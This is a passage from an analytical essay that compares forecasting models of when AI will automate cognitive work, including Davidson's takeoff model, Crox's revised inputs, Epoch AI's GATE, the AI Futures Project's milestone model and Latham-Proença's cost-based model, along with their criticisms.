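5. Multiplying 10^27 by 10^5.4 gives 2.5 × 10^32, close to the 2 × 10^32 that Crox entered in the model.

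The new requirement is almost 4 OOMs below Davidson's. These are the dates Crox obtained:

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Allowing for uncertainty, he summarised the result as "around 2030".

The model's curve does not quite match the assumption behind the new requirement. With full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP and an unchanged gap, the model's threshold for automating 6 percent of the general economy is about 10^27. In the model, late-2024 AI can therefore already do 6 percent of all cognitive work, enough to trigger wake-up, whereas Crox had assumed it could do 2.5 percent of research. He noticed that the curve made automation jump too quickly in 2025 and expected a smoother rise. Raising the requirement to 5 × 10^32 would lower the model's economy-wide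 share to 2.5 percent. This would require less than five more months of progress at 12-fold a year, so the mismatch distorts the early milestones more than the final date.

### The scenarios and the first two years

For more detailed forecasts, Crox calculated three scenarios in spreadsheets, without any help from AI in research until about a year before full automation.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
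|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks AI could automate in 2024 | 10 percent | 2.5 percent | 1 percent |
| Distance from 1 to 100 percent | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Growth in compute and algorithms | Continues at current rates | Slows moderately | Slows sharply |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2027–2028 | 2035–2036 |

The aggressive scenario was wrong, because AI could not do all cognitive work by December 2026. Crox thought the scenario best matched the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected AI to make AI research about twice as fast by the end of 2025. METR estimated a speed-up of that size at Anthropic in October 2026, about ten months later than Amodei expected.

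In the central scenario, AI could automate at least 10 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2025. The scenario also described agents that had begun to work, though even the best were expensive, short of context and prone to silly mistakes. This description was accurate. Programmers began trusting AI with substantial projects that December, while a web-browsing agent given an article to copy invented its footnotes. By Davidson's formula, automating 10 percent of research multiplies output by 1.1 to 1.4. The percentage is harder to check because METR's repeated trial with programmers was too imprecise to confirm or exclude a gain of that size.

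Crox predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could automate at least 20 percent of research tasks, which would make research 1.25 to 1.95 times as productive. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic fits this prediction, but how well depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR attributed 80 percent of it to AI. If so, AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

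Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. One version of this argument uses the formula:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. A share of just under half would mean AI sped up progress by a factor of up to 1.5, which is still within the range for 20 percent automation.

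Crox was less accurate about the effects of partial automation. He expected the overall pace of AI progress to barely increase before 2028, but METR found that it had already doubled at one leading company. His closing summary also puts automation of all cognitive work at 30 percent in 2026, while the evidence supports 5 to 20 percent. He predicted mass layoffs directly attributed to AI in some industries, but the clearest effect in the employment data is much weaker, a decline in jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI.

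The conservative scenario looks wrong for a different reason. In that scenario, AI does not significantly speed up AI research until the early 2030s, partly because algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year. Most Claude models of 2026 used modest amounts of physical compute, as a pessimist might have expected, but better algorithms more than made up for the modest compute.

### Placing 2026 models on the original scale

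Under Davidson's best guesses, AI automates its first task at 10^30 effective FLOP. A 2026 Claude model trained with 10^26 physical FLOP reaches that point only if algorithms have become 10,000 times as efficient since the base year. The table shows the model's effective compute under different rates of algorithmic progress and the share of tasks it could automate on the original curve.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Counting from 2022 | Counting from 2020 |
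|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson) | 3 × 10^26, no tasks | 5 × 10^26, no tasks |
| 3-fold | 8 × 10^27, no tasks | 7 × 10^28, no tasks |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^29, no tasks | 4.7 × 10^30, 6 percent |
| 9-fold | 6.6 × 10^29, no tasks | 5.3 × 10^31, 17 percent |

In most of these cases, the original thresholds imply that AI could not profitably take over any task in 2026, which is false. If algorithms improved threefold a year, even a model trained with ten times more physical compute would automate nothing. The thresholds fit the evidence only if algorithms improved at least sixfold every year, probably since 2020. The two-year gap between the base years hardly matters at Davidson's rate of progress, but it makes a 36-fold difference if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

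The other possibility is that 10^36 FLOP was too high. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2022 and AI could automate 5 to 20 percent of tasks, Davidson's curve implies that full automation would take between 8 × 10^31 and 2 × 10^33 FLOP. Crox's figure, which he based on older models and on research tasks alone, falls within this range.

The claim that the original requirement applied to the algorithms of 2020 also had little evidence behind it. Cotra assumed that AI algorithms were about 2.5 OOMs less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander relays David Schneider-Joseph's observation that most of her comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. They are therefore weak grounds for tying the requirement to 2020 algorithms and counting all later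 algorithmic progress as movement towards it.

### How much the date depends on the assumed share and the gap

Under Crox's method, the estimated size of existing models has almost no effect on the date. If o1's effective compute were ten times the estimate, the requirement would also be ten times higher, and the distance between them would stay the same. The date depends on the share AI can automate now, the gap that remains and the speed of progress.

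The assumed share has surprisingly little effect on the date of full automation. Lowering the share from 2.5 percent to 1 percent multiplies the requirement by 4, and raising it from 2.5 percent to 10 percent divides the requirement by about 8. At 12-fold growth a year, the difference between 1 and 10 percent shifts the date by only 1.4 years.

The gap has a larger effect. Applying the same calculation to the end of 2026, with 12-fold growth and no further acceleration, gives these years for full automation:

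| Gap from 20 to 100 percent | 5 percent automated in 2026 | 20 percent automated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 2029 | 2028 |
| 4 OOMs | 2031 | 2030 |
| 6 OOMs | 2033 | 2032 |

Crox fixes the lower end of the curve using what AI can already do and measures upwards from there, so a wider gap delays full automation, whereas in Davidson's model a wider gap brings it forward.

He lowered the requirement but left the gap at 4 OOMs, although Davidson expected an easier AGI to come with a narrower gap. Davidson's ranges suggest a gap of about 3 OOMs for a requirement near 10^32, which would bring the dates in the table forward by almost a year. However, AI's abilities remain uneven, which suggests a wider gap, closer to 5 OOMs. No one can measure the gap directly yet, because AI has not automated the hardest tasks.

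Progress could also speed up or slow down. If growth slowed to 5.6-fold a year, the rate Crox assumed for the early 2030s in his central scenario, crossing the same distance would take 44 percent longer. If AI instead made progress 2.5 times as fast, as in Davidson's simulations, a 4-OOM gap would take about a year and a half. Part of that acceleration may already be under way, so multiplying recent growth by 2.5 risks counting it twice.

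### Kannegieter's arguments for later dates

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five reasons to expect full automation later than 2040, the interactive model's date. Most are less persuasive now that forecasters can use measured progress.

He worried that AI-generated text would pollute the internet while lawsuits, unions and publishers restricted access to good material. He cited an estimate that high-quality text might run out by 2026. But OpenAI's pretraining results improved unusually quickly that year, at least on its own code. Crox expected data shortages to limit training only at around 10^30 physical FLOP, 10,000 times more than most Claude models of 2026 used.

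His evidence that models of the 2020 type could not reason abstractly included the ARC puzzles. The best program scored 31 percent on them in November 2023, before reasoning models appeared, while people averaged 84 percent. If the training method for reasoning models counts as a new invention, he was right that progress needed one, but finding it did not cause the long pause he feared.

He argued on economic grounds that automation would raise GDP less than Davidson assumed. A bank might replace a trader who brings in $150,000 a year and earns $100,000 with a program that brings in $140,000 with no salary to pay, which would raise the bank's profit but lower its output. Displaced workers may also end up in less productive jobs, as many telephone operators did. These are good objections to Davidson's growth forecasts, but they hardly affect Crox's date, because spending on training was growing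 about 2.5-fold a year and faster GDP growth would add only a few percentage points to that rate.

Kannegieter's fourth argument was that extra researchers duplicate more work than Davidson allowed. Lowering the exponent for this effect from 0.7 to 0.1 moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who tried the same change found a delay of two years with aggressive settings and three with his own. He added that making existing researchers twice as fast with a tool differs from hiring twice as many. The update also weakens the argument, since measured progress already includes any duplication. With a stronger penalty, research returns would have to be higher to produce the same threefold growth.

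The remaining argument, that China might invade Taiwan, does not depend on the model. TSMC made about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Kannegieter estimated that losing it would delay AI by 20 months while competitors caught up. He cited a forecast of a 30 percent chance of invasion by 2030, which makes the expected delay about six months. This estimate may be too low, because he counted the time needed to match TSMC's technology but not to replace its output. Rapid progress in algorithms would shorten the delay, though researchers would still need chips to test their ideas.

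## How later models changed the thresholds and the gap

Crox kept the design of Davidson's model, but other modellers changed it. Epoch AI kept the single scale of effective compute but let investors choose how much to spend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, stopped measuring the share of all tasks and now forecasts when AI will take over particular kinds of research work. Rafael Latham-Proença of Coefficient Giving replaced the compute threshold with a comparison of costs.

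### GATE's line from compute to automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* uses a simpler curve than Davidson's. AI starts to automate new tasks at a compute level S and finishes at a level T. Between them, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, C:

share automated = 10% + 90% × log(C ÷ S) ÷ log(T ÷ S)

The share of tasks automated stays at 10 percent until training compute reaches S, then rises to 100 percent at T. The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure from Cotra's report. The largest training run at the start of the simulation, in 2025, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By default, S lies 45 percent of the way from there to T, counted in orders of magnitude (OOMs), at about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. Each OOM beyond S automates another 15 percent of tasks, so going from 20 to 100 percent takes a little over 5 OOMs, compared with 4 in Davidson's best guess.

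The percentages in the two models measure different things. GATE covers all labour, including physical work, and its initial 10 percent includes jobs that ordinary computers took over decades ago. Epoch chose 10 percent partly because computing had grown to about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, which in GATE's equations implies that machines were doing about 10 percent of tasks.

Because S depends on T, making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest ones harder. Raising T by 3 OOMs raises S by 1.35 OOMs unless the user also changes the 45 percent figure. Davidson's formula has the opposite side effect when a user holds the 20 percent threshold fixed.

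The default requirement is also more demanding than it looks, because GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, while Cotra estimated her figure for 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year in between, the requirement should have fallen by a factor of about 240.

GATE partly offsets this by letting developers make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the AI, though at a worse rate than Davidson assumed. If a task needs 100 times more training compute than the largest run so far, AI can still do it, but takes 10,000 times more compute to run. By default, GATE limits this increase to 100,000-fold, which makes up for a training run about 300 times too small. A training run of 10^34 FLOP could therefore be enough to automate everything, though the AI would need far more compute to run on the hardest tasks.

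### Investors who know the future

GATE replaces Davidson's wake-up rule with a single planner who decides for the whole world. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. The planner aims to make people as well off as possible over the long run, giving less weight to later consumption. Expanding the stock of chips quickly is disproportionately expensive.

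The planner knows the automation curve in advance, so investment rises before AI earns anything. With the default inputs, the planner immediately spends 20 percent of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Actual spending on AI computing was about $200 billion in 2024. Epoch calls this result unrealistic in its announcement of *GATE*.

With an optional setting, the planner gives some probability to curves on which automation stops for good at, say, 30 or 60 percent. When AI passes one of these points, the planner rules out that possibility and can invest with more confidence. This models wake-up better than a fixed 6 percent threshold does, because investors respond to evidence about how far automation can go. But the user has to supply the probabilities, and nobody has a good way to estimate them.

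In GATE, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year. The model assumes that any task can be automated with enough compute, and that AI can replace people at physical work without robots or other new equipment. Epoch AI says that these results are not its forecasts and that the model's numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. It also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best plan, so users should check surprising results by changing the inputs slightly.

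Economists have criticised both the curve and the planner. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) gave about a one in a thousand chance of world growth reaching 23 percent in 2027, which is GATE's default forecast. Benzell argued that non-physical work might be only a quarter of employment, so even if AI could do all of it immediately, nobody could automate the rest by 2027. When he entered the highest compute requirement the website accepts, 10^41 FLOP, the model still forecast 10 percent growth in 2030. Users therefore cannot explore a future on the website in which AI has little economic effect.

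When Fradkin narrowed the gap, full automation came later, as it does in Davidson's model. He found it suspicious that the results depended so much on an input nobody can estimate.

Benzell objected mainly to GATE's planner, because competing companies duplicate each other's training runs and governments affect how much a country saves and invests. He would prefer users to enter the saving rate themselves, which would bring GATE closer to Davidson's fixed growth rates. GATE's investment rule explains why people would spend on AI before it is profitable, but it doesn't give a believable estimate of how much they would spend, because real investors don't agree on a plan or know the automation curve.

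### Milestones in AI research

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows the leading AI company and forecasts when its systems will reach certain milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It can do all of the company's software research.
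- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest equivalent to Davidson's AGI.

The model still uses effective compute, but its modellers no longer estimate the requirement from the brain. In the original version, they extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and guessed what length would correspond to an Automated Coder.

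That guess is difficult, and Kokotajlo was unsure whether AI that completes month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would be enough, or whether the tasks would have to be a century long. The date depends just as much on the shape of the trend. The modellers expect each doubling of task length to take less progress than the last, because AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. With a steady exponential trend instead, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder was five years later, in 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the input that controls this effect can move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 inputs instead of 33 and again measures automation as a percentage, but only for AI research.

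### Smaller speed-ups before coding is automated

The group's earlier model, built for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with median inputs. The new model predicts one in December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

In the old model, a lasting doubling of research speed produced a lasting doubling in the growth of software efficiency, because the model left out the fact that improvements get harder to find. The old model also overestimated how much partly capable AI would speed up research. If a superhuman coder would make research nine times as fast, the old model made research three times as fast at the halfway point, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The new model has a smaller speed-up at that point. A programming error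 caused about half of this overestimate.

Roughly another year comes from including the computing power needed for experiments, which the old model left out. The remaining two years come from assuming slower growth in staff and computing, and from new estimates of other inputs.

After coding is automated, progress depends mainly on research taste. The distance to a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, how quickly it improves with more effective compute, and how fast ideas get harder to find. With median inputs, better taste alone cannot sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

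### The latest dates

Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029 in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. A further update in mid-2026 moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. Since that update, all the forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

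In the same update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the compute requirement, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. The modellers prefer the speed-up method, and a simple version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

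log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-2026, that gives spring 2028. But Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for the present speed-up. Starting from that value, the same calculation takes 44 months and gives early 2030.

All three methods produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

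The update also made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model now includes the time needed to train a new system before a better algorithm is useful, which partly addresses Schneider-Joseph's complaint about missing delays in Davidson's model.

Milestones are easier to check than a percentage of the world's cognitive work, since an AI company would know whether it still needed its programmers. But they are a poor guide to automation in the rest of the economy. Software engineers earn only a small part of all pay, so an Automated Coder could arrive well before 20 percent automation. The modellers call their translation from research ability to general ability very rough. They also leave out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and economic growth. To allow for these effects, Lifland put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years at 60 percent,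 up from the model's 43 percent.

### Automation when machines become cheaper than people

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) assumes, as is common in economics, that a firm automates a task once a machine can do it for no more than a person would cost. In the model, machine costs fall at a steady rate, so automation spreads from easy tasks to harder ones. The number of years from 20 to 100 percent automation depends on how much more the hardest tasks cost to automate and how fast costs fall. Davidson's calculation has the same form, with training compute in place of cost.

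The two thresholds differ most when wages differ. Suppose AI can prepare a set of accounts for $20, while an accountant charges $100 in one country and $10 in another. A firm in the richer country automates the task now. If AI costs halve every three years, a firm in the poorer country waits three years. In Davidson's model, a large enough training run makes the task automatable in both countries at once, if there are enough chips. His definition requires automation to be profitable, but his model has no separate threshold for cost. A cost threshold can also represent an AI that is capable of a task but too expensive to run.

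However, Latham-Proença doubts that anyone can compare the costs of software, robots and the equipment they need, or estimate how difficult every task is. He therefore enters the length of the transition directly, with a central value of 15 years. On his S-shaped curve, going from 20 to 95 percent of the tasks that people do at the start takes about nine years. This is close to Davidson's guess of ten years for actual use, but the agreement is little evidence for either figure because Latham-Proença chose the 15 years himself. He also leaves the starting date open, so the note does not forecast when AGI will arrive.

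| | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* | AI Futures Project | Latham-Proença |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | AGI requirement, gap, growth in spending, returns to research | AGI requirement, gap, returns to research, saving preferences, cost of rapid expansion | Coding trends, research taste, staff and computing | Length of transition, final share automated, growth rates |
| Threshold | Training compute for each task, plus enough chips to replace people | Training compute for each task, partly replaceable by running compute | Effective compute for an Automated Coder, then research taste | Machine cost no higher than human cost |
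| In place of the 4-OOM gap | Not applicable | A little over 5 OOMs from 20 to 100 percent | Progress from coding to research taste to all expert work | Spread of task costs, entered as 15 years |
| Feedbacks | Investment, output, chip and software research | Investment, output, chip and software research | Software research only | More automation lets capital grow faster |
| Main outputs | Dates for 20 and 100 percent, takeoff length | Automation, investment and economic growth | Dates for research milestones and superintelligence | Growth paths and the lag between rich and poor countries |
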